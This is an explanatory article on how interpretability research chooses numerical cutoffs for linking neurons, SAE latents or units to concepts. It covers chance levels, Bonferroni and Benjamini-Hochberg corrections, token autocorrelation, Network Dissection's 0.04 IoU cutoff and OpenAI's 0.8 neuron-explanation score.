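# Correlation cutoffs in interpretability: deciding that a model component matters or tracks a feature

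## What a cutoff decides, and the statistics behind it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what goes on inside a trained neural network. Much of the work consists of matching small parts of the network to properties of its inputs. A researcher records how strongly one part responds to each of many inputs, then checks how closely those responses track a property, such as whether a photograph shows a dog, a sentence is in French, or a stretch of protein binds zinc. If the agreement reaches a numerical cutoff, which someone has to choose, the part gets a label such as "dog neuron".

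A *component* is any internal unit that yields one number per input, and that number is its *activation*. The simplest components are single neurons and the units of an image network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows any function that turns an input into a single number. It excludes attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, because a head outputs many numbers. A head counts as a component if a researcher reduces its output to one number. A *concept* is a property of the input that people can name and label.

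Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now also look at the *latents* of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

x̂ = W f + b

Here x̂ approximates the layer's activations at one token (a word or piece of a word), each column of W is a direction, b is a constant offset, and f holds the activations of the latents, nearly all of which are zero. The SAEs in their experiments had 16,384 latents and were set to have about 20 active per token, so the average latent is active on roughly one token in 800. This rarity causes problems for several of the scores below.

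The researcher computes an *association score* for a component and a concept, or for two components, and declares a link if the score reaches the *cutoff*. The result can be a false positive, where no link of the claimed kind exists, or a missed link, where a real link scores below the cutoff. For a given score and set of inputs, raising the cutoff reduces false positives but misses more real links, so changing the cutoff can't reduce both errors.

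### The scores

Pearson correlation uses the activations as they come. Write aᵢ for the activation on input i, cᵢ for the concept (1 if present, 0 if absent) and bars for averages:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)² )

The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. The same calculation can compare two components, with the second one's activations replacing c.

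Precision, recall, F1 and IoU (intersection over union) also require the component's activation to be binary, so the researcher first sets an *activation threshold* above which the component counts as active. This threshold is separate from the cutoff and affects all four scores. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require an activation threshold. If every input with the concept is paired with every input without it, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the input with the concept has the higher activation, counting ties as half.

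Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sentences contain a concept, a neuron is active on 60, and 30 are in both groups. The last column gives roughly what a neuron would score if it were active on 60 random sentences, three of which would be expected to contain the concept.

| Score | Calculation | This neuron | Random neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | both ÷ active = 30/60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Recall | both ÷ concept present = 30/50 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
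| IoU | both ÷ either = 30/80 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| F1 | 2 × both ÷ (active + present) = 60/110 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | pairs in the right order, on/off activations | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Pearson | formula above, on/off activations | 0.52 | 0 |

This neuron therefore passes a cutoff of 0.5 on F1 or correlation but fails it on IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues derive F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank candidates in the same order, and an F1 of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of one third.

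The values in the random column depend on the *base rates*, the shares of inputs on which the concept is present and on which the component is active. If both are 50%, a component with no link to the concept gets an F1 of about 0.5 and an IoU of about 0.33. Without the base rates, a reader can't tell whether a score of 0.5 is ten times the chance level or equal to it.

Precision and recall each have a blind side. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" gets perfect precision, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" gets perfect recall, because the neuron is active on every dog. Only "pet" gets an IoU of 1. (Their paper swaps the two names, because it treats the activation as the thing to predict; both conventions are in circulation, and a reader has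 to check which one a study uses.)

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. One deletes half of a concept's labels at random, and the other adds as many random false labels as there are true ones. A usable score should drop in both. Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests, while precision, recall and AUROC each failed one. They trace most of the failures to rare concepts. For example, suppose a concept occurs in 100 of 100,000 tokens, and a typical concept token has a higher activation than 99% of the tokens without the concept. AUROC is then about 0.99, even though about 1,000 tokens without the concept have higher activations than that typical token, ten times the number of tokens with the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues present passing the tests only as a minimum requirement.

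### What chance alone produces

A neuron that has nothing to do with French will still have a nonzero correlation with French labels over 1,000 sentences, because some French sentences will happen to coincide with high activations. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the correlation a few thousand times gives the *null distribution*, the spread of scores to expect if there were no link. For n independent inputs, it centres on zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A slightly more precise version first applies the Fisher transformation, artanh(r). *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) explains that the transformed value is close to normal with variance 1/(n − 3) if the samples are independent. At n = 1,000, both versions give a standard deviation of 0.032.

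The *p-value* of an observed correlation is the share of the null distribution that lies at least as far from zero as that correlation. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05, and so accept a 5% risk of a false positive in each test where there is no link.

The 5% false-positive rate applies to each test separately, so false positives accumulate as the number of tests grows. Meskaldji, Cammoun and colleagues (2010), writing about brain imaging in *Efficient statistical analysis of large correlated multivariate datasets*, point out that 10,000 comparisons at the 5% level yield 500 expected false positives even if there are no real effects. In 2009, researchers who didn't correct for this found "active" brain regions in a dead salmon, the case that gives *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) its title. An interpretability study that tests every neuron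 against every concept has the same problem.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error probability by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests and an accepted error probability of 5%, a link needs p below 0.000005, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the study at or below 5%. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) applies the correction to associations between neurons and concepts in models of tabular data. The correction lowers *power*, the probability of detecting a real link.

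Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a looser target in 1995. Their procedure limits the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the declared links. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes this criterion as common in exploratory work, where a few wrong leads are tolerable. The steps are:

1. Choose a tolerable rate q, say 0.05, and compute a p-value for each of the m tests.
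2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them from 1 to m.
3. Give rank k the allowance q × k/m.
4. Find the largest rank whose p-value is within its allowance.
5. Declare a link at that rank and at every rank before it, including any whose own p-value exceeded its own allowance.

The procedure compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold and the largest with the full q. The more small p-values there are, the larger a p-value can be and still count as significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence between them.

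A recent study of audio-language models shows the arithmetic at work. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) reports, for each of 72 labels, a test of whether steering a model through a chosen set of neurons produced the target more often than steering through random sets. Before correction 43 labels had p below 0.05. The weakest of them, English in one of the models, had p = 0.035, while the allowance at rank 43 is 0.05 × 43/72, or 0.030. It dropped out and the other 42 stayed. Correction costs little when most of the tests have something real to find. (Other ways to limit the FDR exist, such as the knockoffs that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses on SAE latents with a target of 10%.)

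### Ten thousand neurons

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has 10,000 neurons and 1,000 independent sentences labelled for one concept, and none of the neurons is related to that concept.

The null standard deviation is 0.032. A correlation has a p-value below 0.05 if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, so any neuron with an absolute correlation above about 0.062 counts as significant, and about 500 neurons will. A Bonferroni correction raises the cutoff to 4.57 standard deviations, or an absolute correlation of about 0.144, and most likely no neuron will pass it.

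Suppose one neuron has a true correlation of 0.1. Its measured correlation varies around 0.1 with the same standard deviation of 0.032, so it exceeds the 0.062 cutoff about 89% of the time. The correction that removed 500 false positives raises the cutoff to 0.144, which the neuron's measured correlation exceeds only about 8% of the time.

Benjamini-Hochberg falls in between, and where exactly depends on how much there is to find. If 200 of the 10,000 neurons have a real correlation of 0.1, and the tests are independent, the expected results are roughly these:

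| Rule | Cutoff (absolute correlation) | Real links found, of 200 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 0.062 | 177 | 490 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 0.05 | 0.11 | 70 | 4 |
| Bonferroni | 0.144 | 16 | 0.05 |

If only a few links were real, the middle row would be closer to the bottom one. Meskaldji and colleagues make the same point about brain images, where FDR methods gain little power over Bonferroni-style ones if real effects are few relative to the number of tests.

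Each of the 16 neurons in the bottom row had to show a correlation of at least 0.144 to pass the cutoff, so its correlation looks at least 44% stronger than it is. Any cutoff on a noisy score exaggerates the links just above it. The remedy is to remeasure the selected neurons on fresh inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise ask that a neuron's label be evaluated on different data from the data used to choose it.

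The 1/√n rule can also fail for sparse latents. Suppose a latent is active on 1 of the 1,000 sentences and an unrelated concept is present in 10. The active sentence has a 1% chance of being one of those ten, and if it is, the correlation is 0.31, over twice the Bonferroni cutoff. About 100 of 10,000 such latents would pass, although the correction is supposed to limit the chance of even one passing to 5%. The correction fails because its p-value comes from a normal curve, which describes the far tail badly when one or two inputs determine the whole score. Counting the chance overlaps directly gives the correct p-value, 0.01.

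### Significant, strong, important

If the same researcher has a million independent inputs, the null standard deviation shrinks to 0.001, and the cutoff falls to about 0.005 even after Bonferroni correction. (The number of tests matters far less than n. With 1,000 sentences, going from one concept to fifty raises the corrected cutoff only from 0.144 to about 0.168.) A correlation of 0.005 accounts for about 0.0025% of the variation in a neuron's activation, so almost any trivial association will reach it. If the French sentences in the collection are slightly longer than the others, a neuron that responds to sentence length will be counted as a French neuron, with a very small p-value.

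A p-value helps judge whether a link differs from chance, but not how strong it is. With a large enough sample, the p-value will be small for any link that is not exactly zero. Judging strength requires comparing the correlation itself with what it would be without a link. The raw number can mislead. Geirnaert and colleagues reconstructed features of a spoken story from the brain recordings of 121 listeners. One of the highest correlations was for loudness filtered to between 1 and 1.1 cycles per second, a signal with almost no information about the speech, because a slow, regular wave is easy to match. They conclude that a correlation needs its own null distribution before anyone compares it with another.

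A third question is whether the component affects what the network does, which can't be determined from a tiny p-value or a high score. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which two coordinates of a layer always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. The first correlates perfectly with the output, yet changing it has no effect. Observation alone can't show which coordinate the output depends on, because their values never differ.

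The gap also appears in real models. Guo and colleagues studied four pairs of language model and SAE. For each task, they selected sets of up to ten latents by several methods, including correlation with the model's output and gradient attribution, which estimates how much changing a latent would change the output. They then removed (*ablated*) each set on held-out prompts. For every combination of model and task, removing the sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than removing those chosen by correlation. They specified this comparison only after seeing their aggregate results, which weakens the evidence somewhat. They still consider association scores useful for finding candidates, which seems right and is a more modest use than concluding that a component matters.

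*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction more generally. Failing to correct for multiple tests is an estimation error, which standard statistics can fix. No amount of data can fix a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, such as citing the fact that a concept can be read from a network's activations as evidence that the network computes with it.

### Tokens are not independent

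The arithmetic so far treats n as the number of independent inputs. In studies of language models, n is usually the number of tokens, and tokens from the same document resemble one another.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that they could reconstruct 80% of the variance in a layer's activation at one token from the 500 tokens before it. Luo and colleagues also found that after a single latent activates, the layer's activations stay raised along its direction for some tokens, and that this fades more slowly in natural documents than in a control text made of sentences from different documents. Concepts persist across tokens too, as when a document that starts in French usually stays in French to the end.

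Statisticians handle this with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent samples that would make the test behave the same way. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces the idea to Bartlett in 1935. If the resemblance fades by a constant factor with each step, a common approximation for the correlation of two series is

n_eff = n × (1 − ρₐρ꜀) / (1 + ρₐρ꜀)

where ρₐ is the correlation between a component's activation at one token and the next, and ρ꜀ is the same for the concept. Because the two multiply, persistence in just one of them does no harm. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) states the rule: if either series is serially independent, the ordinary test stands. If both persist, the loss can be drastic. In *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022), 40 years of monthly climate observations,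 480 in all, shrink to about 50 or about 25 effective ones, depending on the pattern of persistence.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) gives an example with conversation turns in place of tokens. Over 200 turns, a measure with a turn-to-turn correlation of 0.8 correlates at 0.15 with a yes/no label, and the ordinary test gives p = 0.034. Schessl's correction reduces the 200 turns to an effective 22 and raises p to 0.51. His formula uses only the measure's own persistence, which amounts to assuming that the label hardly ever changes. If the label also had a turn-to-turn correlation of 0.8, the two-series formula would give 44 effective turns and p of about 0.33. The correlation is not significant under either correction, though it would remain significant if the label were independent from turn to turn. In Schessl's own data, 202 conversations from five users, 81 associations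 passed the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery rate (FDR) correction, and 47 of them survived a correction for dependence. The share will differ in other data, but an FDR correction does not account for dependence between observations.

The consequences for an interpretability study can be large. Suppose a million tokens come from 2,000 documents of 500 tokens each, and a neuron and a concept both change only between documents. The effective sample size is then 2,000. The null standard deviation of the correlation is 0.022, compared with 0.001 if every token is treated as independent, and the Bonferroni cutoff for 10,000 neurons is about 0.10 instead of 0.005. A correlation of 0.05 is therefore a little over two standard deviations from zero, not fifty, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong in about 250 of the 10,000 neurons. For a concept that varies from token to token,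 such as "this token is a digit", the effective sample size is much closer to a million, though digits also cluster in tables and dates.

A researcher can avoid the problem by drawing one token per document, or by resampling whole documents, as Schessl does with whole conversations. Shuffling labels token by token does not work. Geirnaert and colleagues tried the equivalent on their brain recordings and got a null distribution that was far too narrow, because the shuffle destroyed the persistence as well as the link between the recordings and the story. They preferred to pair each recording with a real stretch of the story from another moment. For text, a researcher can similarly pair the activations from one document with the labels from another.

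## Network Dissection: labelling image units at an overlap of 0.04

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted to count how many units of an image classifier respond to something a person could name, such as a lamp or a striped pattern. They compared where a unit is active with where a concept is present, and called the unit a detector of that concept if the two areas had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.04. How much overlap this represents depends on the activation threshold and on how much of the images the concept covers.

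### From activations to a label

The concepts come from Broden, a collection of about 60,000 images that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. They merged the labels, so that "left front cat leg" in one dataset counts as both "cat" and "leg". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version of the study, gives the total as 1,197 concepts. These fall into six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels outline a region pixel by pixel, but a scene or texture label applies to the whole image. Software gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

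A unit in a convolutional network applies the same filter all over the image, so it yields a coarse grid of activations, one per location. Each location counts as a separate input here. The method has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's activation at every location.
2. Set the unit's activation threshold at the value it exceeds at 0.5% of all locations in the dataset.
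3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labelled image, filling in values by interpolation, and mark every pixel at or above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compute a single IoU between the marked and the labelled pixels of all images together. Include only images that have some label from the concept's category. (A photograph from the texture collection has no object labels, so an unlabelled dog in it would otherwise count against a dog unit.)
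5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU as its label, and count it as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

A layer's score is its number of *unique detectors*, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects. Ten units that all detect dogs add one to the score.

### What an IoU of 0.04 requires

Suppose a concept covers a share c of the pixels and the unit is active on 0.005 of them. If the two are unrelated, they coincide on 0.005 × c of the pixels, which gives

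chance IoU = 0.005c / (0.005 + c − 0.005c)

The overlap expected by chance is about 0.0025 for a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, the same area as the unit, and a little under 0.005 for one that covers 5%. It never exceeds 0.005, however large the concept, so a cutoff of 0.04 is at least eight times the chance level.

IoU is highest when the smaller area lies entirely inside the larger one. If a concept covers a fraction c of the pixels and is larger than the unit's active area, the maximum is 0.005/c. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels therefore can't reach 0.04, even if every active pixel falls on it. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels can't reach it either, even if the unit is active on all of it.

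The last column of the table gives the precision a unit needs to reach the cutoff, where precision is the share of the unit's active area that lies on the concept. The required precision equals (0.005 + c)/0.13.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Chance IoU | Highest possible IoU | Precision needed for 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 1 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.0040 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.0046 | 0.10 | 42% |
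| 9.1% | 0.0048 | 0.055 | 74% |
| 12.5% | 0.0048 | 0.04 | 100% |

The cutoff is stricter for common colours than for small objects such as lamps. A unit can pass for a small object even if 92% of its active area lies outside the object. Eleven colours divide up all the pixels, so the average colour covers 9.1% of them, and about three quarters of a unit's active area must have that colour for the unit to pass.

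These shares refer to the images that enter the sum, and the category rule in step 4 can change them a lot. Broden has 47 textures with about 140 images each. If each image has one texture label, that makes about 6,600 images, or 11% of the collection. In the extreme case, a unit is active only in those images and covers 4.6% of their area instead of 0.5%. An average texture covers 2.1% of that area, so the chance IoU rises from 0.004 to 0.015. The unit then reaches the 0.04 cutoff for a given texture if it is active there 2.7 times as often as chance predicts, compared with about 9.5 times for a unit active on 0.5% of the area. The rule also hides errors, because a unit's activity in the other 89% of the images doesn't affect its texture score.

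### Why 0.04, and why 0.5%

Bau and colleagues don't explain how they chose 0.04. They argue that the choice matters little for their purpose of comparing networks, because other cutoffs change the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. They state this in one sentence and don't report the counts at other cutoffs. At 0.04, ResNet has the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and training on scenes produces more unique detectors than training on single objects.

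Some of their other results suggest that the count is reasonable to use for comparisons. For example, three AlexNets trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. But the ranking of architectures depends on more than the cutoff. When Zhou and colleagues divide the number of unique detectors by the number of units in the layer, VGG comes first. They acknowledge that the undivided count may favour large networks.

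The journal version gives more support for the activation threshold. Zhou and colleagues varied it from the top 0.25% of locations to the top 4%. The method identified fewer objects below 0.5%, while more units received labels for generic things such as colours and textures above it. In their example, one unit responds to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose threshold the best label for both is "brown".

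The formulas above explain much of this. Raising the activation threshold from 0.5% to 4% raises the highest possible IoU for a concept that covers 12.5% of the pixels from 0.04 to 0.32, and even an unrelated unit then scores 0.031 on it. A loose threshold therefore favours large concepts whatever the unit responds to. The cutoff of 0.04 also can't be carried over to a study with another activation threshold, because it is at least eight times the chance level at 0.5% but would be barely above chance for the largest concepts at 4%.

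### Raters and rotations

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. This network has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and people had already described its units for an earlier study. For each unit, a rater saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of them. The phrase came from either a person or Network Dissection, and the raters didn't know which.

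Raters judged 71% of the automatic labels descriptive at conv5, 54% to 59% at the three middle layers, and only 37% at conv1. They judged labels written by people descriptive more often at every layer, including 91% at conv5 and 82% at conv1. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, which has too few words for the simple patterns that early layers respond to. Zhou and colleagues report that results at conv5 also varied by label type, with 86% for scenes, 75% for objects and 39% for textures.

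The percentages cover only units for which raters had first accepted a human description, 194 of the 256 at conv5. If the automatic labels for the other 62 were all wrong, the share of good labels among all 256 would be about 54%. The ratings also do little to justify the cutoff. The two papers break them down by layer and concept type but not by IoU, so a reader can't tell whether labels with an IoU of 0.05 did worse than labels with 0.15.

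The rotation test bears more directly on false positives. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of conv5 with 256 random mixtures of them, in effect rotating the axes along which they read the layer's activations. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and partial rotations produced smaller drops. If nameable concepts lay in every direction, the mixtures would have matched about as many of them as the original units did. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a marked drop in both. When they retrained the upper layers of a network on top of a rotated layer, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

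This is good evidence against the worry that a search through 1,197 concepts will find some match above 0.04 for almost anything. The 20% that survive are harder to interpret. If the mixtures stood for pure chance, they would suggest that roughly a fifth of the original concepts are matches that the search produces anyway. But they are mixtures of trained units, and some of them may follow a concept for real. The rotation gives a rough upper estimate for one layer, and it can't say which labels to distrust. (INVERT, a later labelling method, attaches a p-value to each label.)

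An untrained network would be a cleaner comparison. Bau and colleagues list an AlexNet with random weights among their networks, but they don't report in their text how many detectors it has. The closest result they discuss is from one network tracked during training, in which object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each.

### Bus detectors that respond to other things

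The sharpest criticism concerns the word "detector". In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested all 49 units that the journal version had labelled as bus detectors in one layer of each of three networks. They ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs through the networks, of which only 300 came from ImageNet's three bus classes. For each unit, they counted the buses among the 100 photographs that activated it most.

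| Network and training images | Units | IoU for "bus" | Buses in top 100 | Units with fewer than 10 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 7 | 0.04–0.15 | 8–53 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 17 | 0.04–0.17 | 0–41 | 10 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 25 | 0.04–0.11 | 0–58 | 15 |

None of the 49 units had as many as 60 buses among its top images, and half had eight or fewer. In an earlier study, some of the Network Dissection researchers had required 75% agreement among a unit's top images before calling it an object detector, a standard that none of these units would have met. Gale and colleagues conclude that the units are somewhat sensitive to buses but produce too many false alarms to be called object detectors.

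Buses make up 0.3% of the test photographs, so a random set of 100 would contain 0.3 of them on average. A unit with eight buses in its top 100 has about 27 times as many as expected by chance, and the best unit has over 190 times as many. Each ImageNet photograph also has only one class label, so a street scene with a bus in the background may count as a false alarm. All 49 units had a higher average activation on buses than on other images.

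The base rate doesn't justify all of them, though. In the GoogLeNet trained on objects, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus", 0.11, had no buses in its top 100 photographs. This may be because the two measures cover different parts of the unit's range of responses. IoU uses the top 0.5% of locations, while the top 100 photographs are the most extreme 0.1% of the test set. The unit could respond most strongly to something else and somewhat less strongly to buses. "Bus" would then describe part of its behaviour, but anyone who looked only at its strongest responses would choose a different label.

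This is roughly the result one would expect from the cutoff. If a concept covers as much area as the unit is active on, an IoU of 0.04 means a precision of 8%, and even 0.17, the best score among the bus units, means 29%. Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some activation threshold, hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. Precision and recall are then both above one half, and the IoU is above one third. Applied to pixels, this standard would require an IoU more than eight times the 2017 cutoff.

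In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) calls 0.04 "surprisingly low" and correctly notes that nobody explains it. He adds that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.3, that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit in ResNet, and that up to 37 ResNet units share the label "airplane". But he misreads the cutoff as meaning that the unit and the concept highlight the same regions in 4% of cases, since a unit with an IoU of 0.04 can have anything from 4% to 100% precision. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, the unit needs 42% precision to reach the cutoff, and its IoU can't exceed 0.1.

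His last two complaints also pull in opposite directions as far as the cutoff goes. A higher one would leave fewer airplane units, but it would also leave fewer concepts with any unit at all. They are better arguments against the idea that a network stores each concept in a unit of its own. (Freiesleben objects as well that overlap says nothing about whether the network uses the unit, which takes removal tests to find out.)

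### Counting for comparison

Bau and colleagues hinted at the best case for keeping 0.04, and Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) state it explicitly in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*. They kept the cutoff when they applied Network Dissection to networks that diagnose chest X-rays. They concede that it affects how many detectors a network has, but they are interested in the difference between networks. For example, when they gave rare diseases more weight in training, the number of detectors rose from 65 to 100, although the network didn't get better at classifying.

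This works to the extent that the cutoff distorts both counts equally. Concept sizes are the same for every network tested on the same images, so their effect should largely cancel out. The effect of the number of units doesn't cancel if one network is larger. And if one network has many weak matches while another has a few strong ones, their order will change with the cutoff. Reporting the counts at several cutoffs would show whether this happens, and takes almost no extra computation once the IoU values exist.

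The argument also doesn't extend to comparisons between studies. Khakzar and colleagues add up overlaps only over images that contain the concept, so a unit's score doesn't drop if it is active all over healthy X-rays. This makes their 0.04 cutoff easier to reach than the original, so their count of 100 detectors isn't comparable to a count from 2017.

### Other scores need other cutoffs

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, propose a score that, unlike IoU, ignores how well the areas coincide:

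Detection Accuracy = images where the unit's active area touches the concept ÷ images that contain the concept

They wanted it for labels that join several concepts with "and", "or" and "not", because lengthening a label nearly always raises its IoU. For one of their units, the best single concept had an IoU of 0.049, enough to pass the 0.04 cutoff. A ten-concept label, which included bullrings, pitches, baseball fields and tennis courts and excluded football fields and railings, raised the IoU to 0.169. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and a one-word label can pass at 0.04 while covering only a small part of what the unit responds to.

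Across four networks, three-concept labels had a higher IoU than single-concept labels for at least 99.8% of the units. The single-concept label had the higher Detection Accuracy for 38% of the units in AlexNet and for 54% to 56% in the other three networks. Makinwa and colleagues also measured the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with 512 units on images where a unit was active and its single concept was present. That accuracy correlated at 0.58 with the unit's Detection Accuracy and at only 0.04 with its IoU.

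The new score, Detection Accuracy, is like recall in that it does not penalise activity away from the concept. A unit that is active somewhere in every image will overlap almost any large object, so the score favours the large concepts that IoU disfavours. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to choose the labels, 438 of the 512 units got labels with only one concept, and the correlations with the network's accuracy fell. They recommend using it to evaluate labels and to decide when to stop lengthening them.

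Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, used published counts to examine how far a conclusion depends on the cutoff. Their tool follows the labels of neurons while a network trains. It can take those labels from Network Dissection or from newer methods such as CLIP-Dissect, which needs no hand-labelled images because it relies on a model trained to match pictures with text. A neuron counts as interpretable if its similarity to the best-matching concept exceeds a cutoff. Raising that cutoff necessarily lowered the number of interpretable neurons in a ResNet-18, but the conclusion that later layers respond to more complex things, such as objects and scenes, held at both 0.1 and 0.3. When the cutoff was too high, some layers had no interpretable neurons to compare.

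These values apply only to CLIP-Dissect, and Khan and colleagues say that users must retune the cutoff for each labelling method. A similarity of 0.1 in CLIP-Dissect can't be compared directly with an IoU of 0.1, because the two measures have different chance levels and maximum values. Retuning also doesn't make the methods agree on the labels. For one neuron in the last block of that ResNet-18, the best concept was a texture according to CLIP-Dissect and "amphitheatre" according to Network Dissection.

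## OpenAI's neuron explanations: counting scores of 0.8 and above

Network Dissection can only label a unit with a concept from a fixed list. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 described neurons in its own words instead. It wrote a short explanation for every neuron of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, and each explanation was scored automatically. OpenAI announced that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The score is a Pearson correlation, and how demanding a cutoff of 0.8 is depends heavily on the text used for scoring.

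### From an explanation to a score

The method has three steps:

1. **Explain.** The researchers run a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL and record each neuron's activation at every token. GPT-4 sees the excerpts with the highest activations and writes an explanation, such as "days of the week".
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then gets only the explanation and some excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
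3. **Score.** The researchers correlate the predictions with the real activations.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) says that the collection had 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each and that GPT-4 received the top five. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), says there were 50,000 excerpts and that GPT-4 received the top 20.

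OpenAI's released code gives the exact definition of the score in *neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*. The simulator gives a probability for each possible activation value, and the prediction for a token is the expected value. If it gives 10% to an activation of 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the prediction is 1.1. The score is Pearson's r, with these predictions in place of the concept labels. The code computes it over all tokens of all scored excerpts together, rather than averaging one correlation per excerpt. The units of the 0–10 scale don't matter, because multiplying all predictions by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. If the simulator predicts zero everywhere, the score is undefined.

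Bills and colleagues also used a more direct score, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. To compute it, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far GPT-2's output shifted. The score is one minus the ratio of that shift to the shift from replacing the activations with their mean. Because this takes a lot of compute, they mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy.

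### An average of 0.15

The average explanation scored only 0.15, as *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports, and scores fell in deeper layers. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variance in the activations, and a correlation of 0.8 accounts for 64%.

OpenAI says a score of 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the explanations "account for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". That fits the 64% if "most" refers to the excerpts in the sample. The announcement doesn't explain why the cutoff is 0.8 rather than 0.7 or 0.9. OpenAI also says that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons aren't very interesting.

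Later papers disagree about how many neurons scored 0.8 or above. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives approximately 1,000, or 0.33%. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives 1,700, or about 0.6%, which is also consistent with "over 1,000". More than 99% of the neurons fall below the cutoff by either count.

A low score has several possible causes. The neuron may respond to many unrelated things, GPT-4 may have missed a simple pattern, or the explanation may be right and the simulation poor. OpenAI found that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4, so some of the neurons below 0.8 are probably missed links. (Nor does the average of 0.15 mean much without a baseline, such as the scores for a transformer with random weights.)

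Bills and colleagues also looked for directions, or weighted mixtures of a layer's neurons, that were easy to explain. They started from random directions and alternated between explaining a direction and adjusting it to raise its score. In layer 10 the resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that the layer contains directions that are easier to explain than its neurons, though their scores are high partly because the search optimised for them.

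### What the sample does to the score

Bills and colleagues scored explanations on two kinds of sample. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a "random-only" sample of five random excerpts and a "top-and-random" sample, which combines five random excerpts with five of those with the highest activations. The second kind makes the score less noisy but biases it towards high activations.

Random excerpts alone are a poor test of an explanation for a neuron that is rarely active. Five excerpts of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens. If a neuron is active on 1 token in 1,000, independently from token to token, there is a 73% chance that it is inactive on all 320. In that case, there is no activity to test the explanation against.

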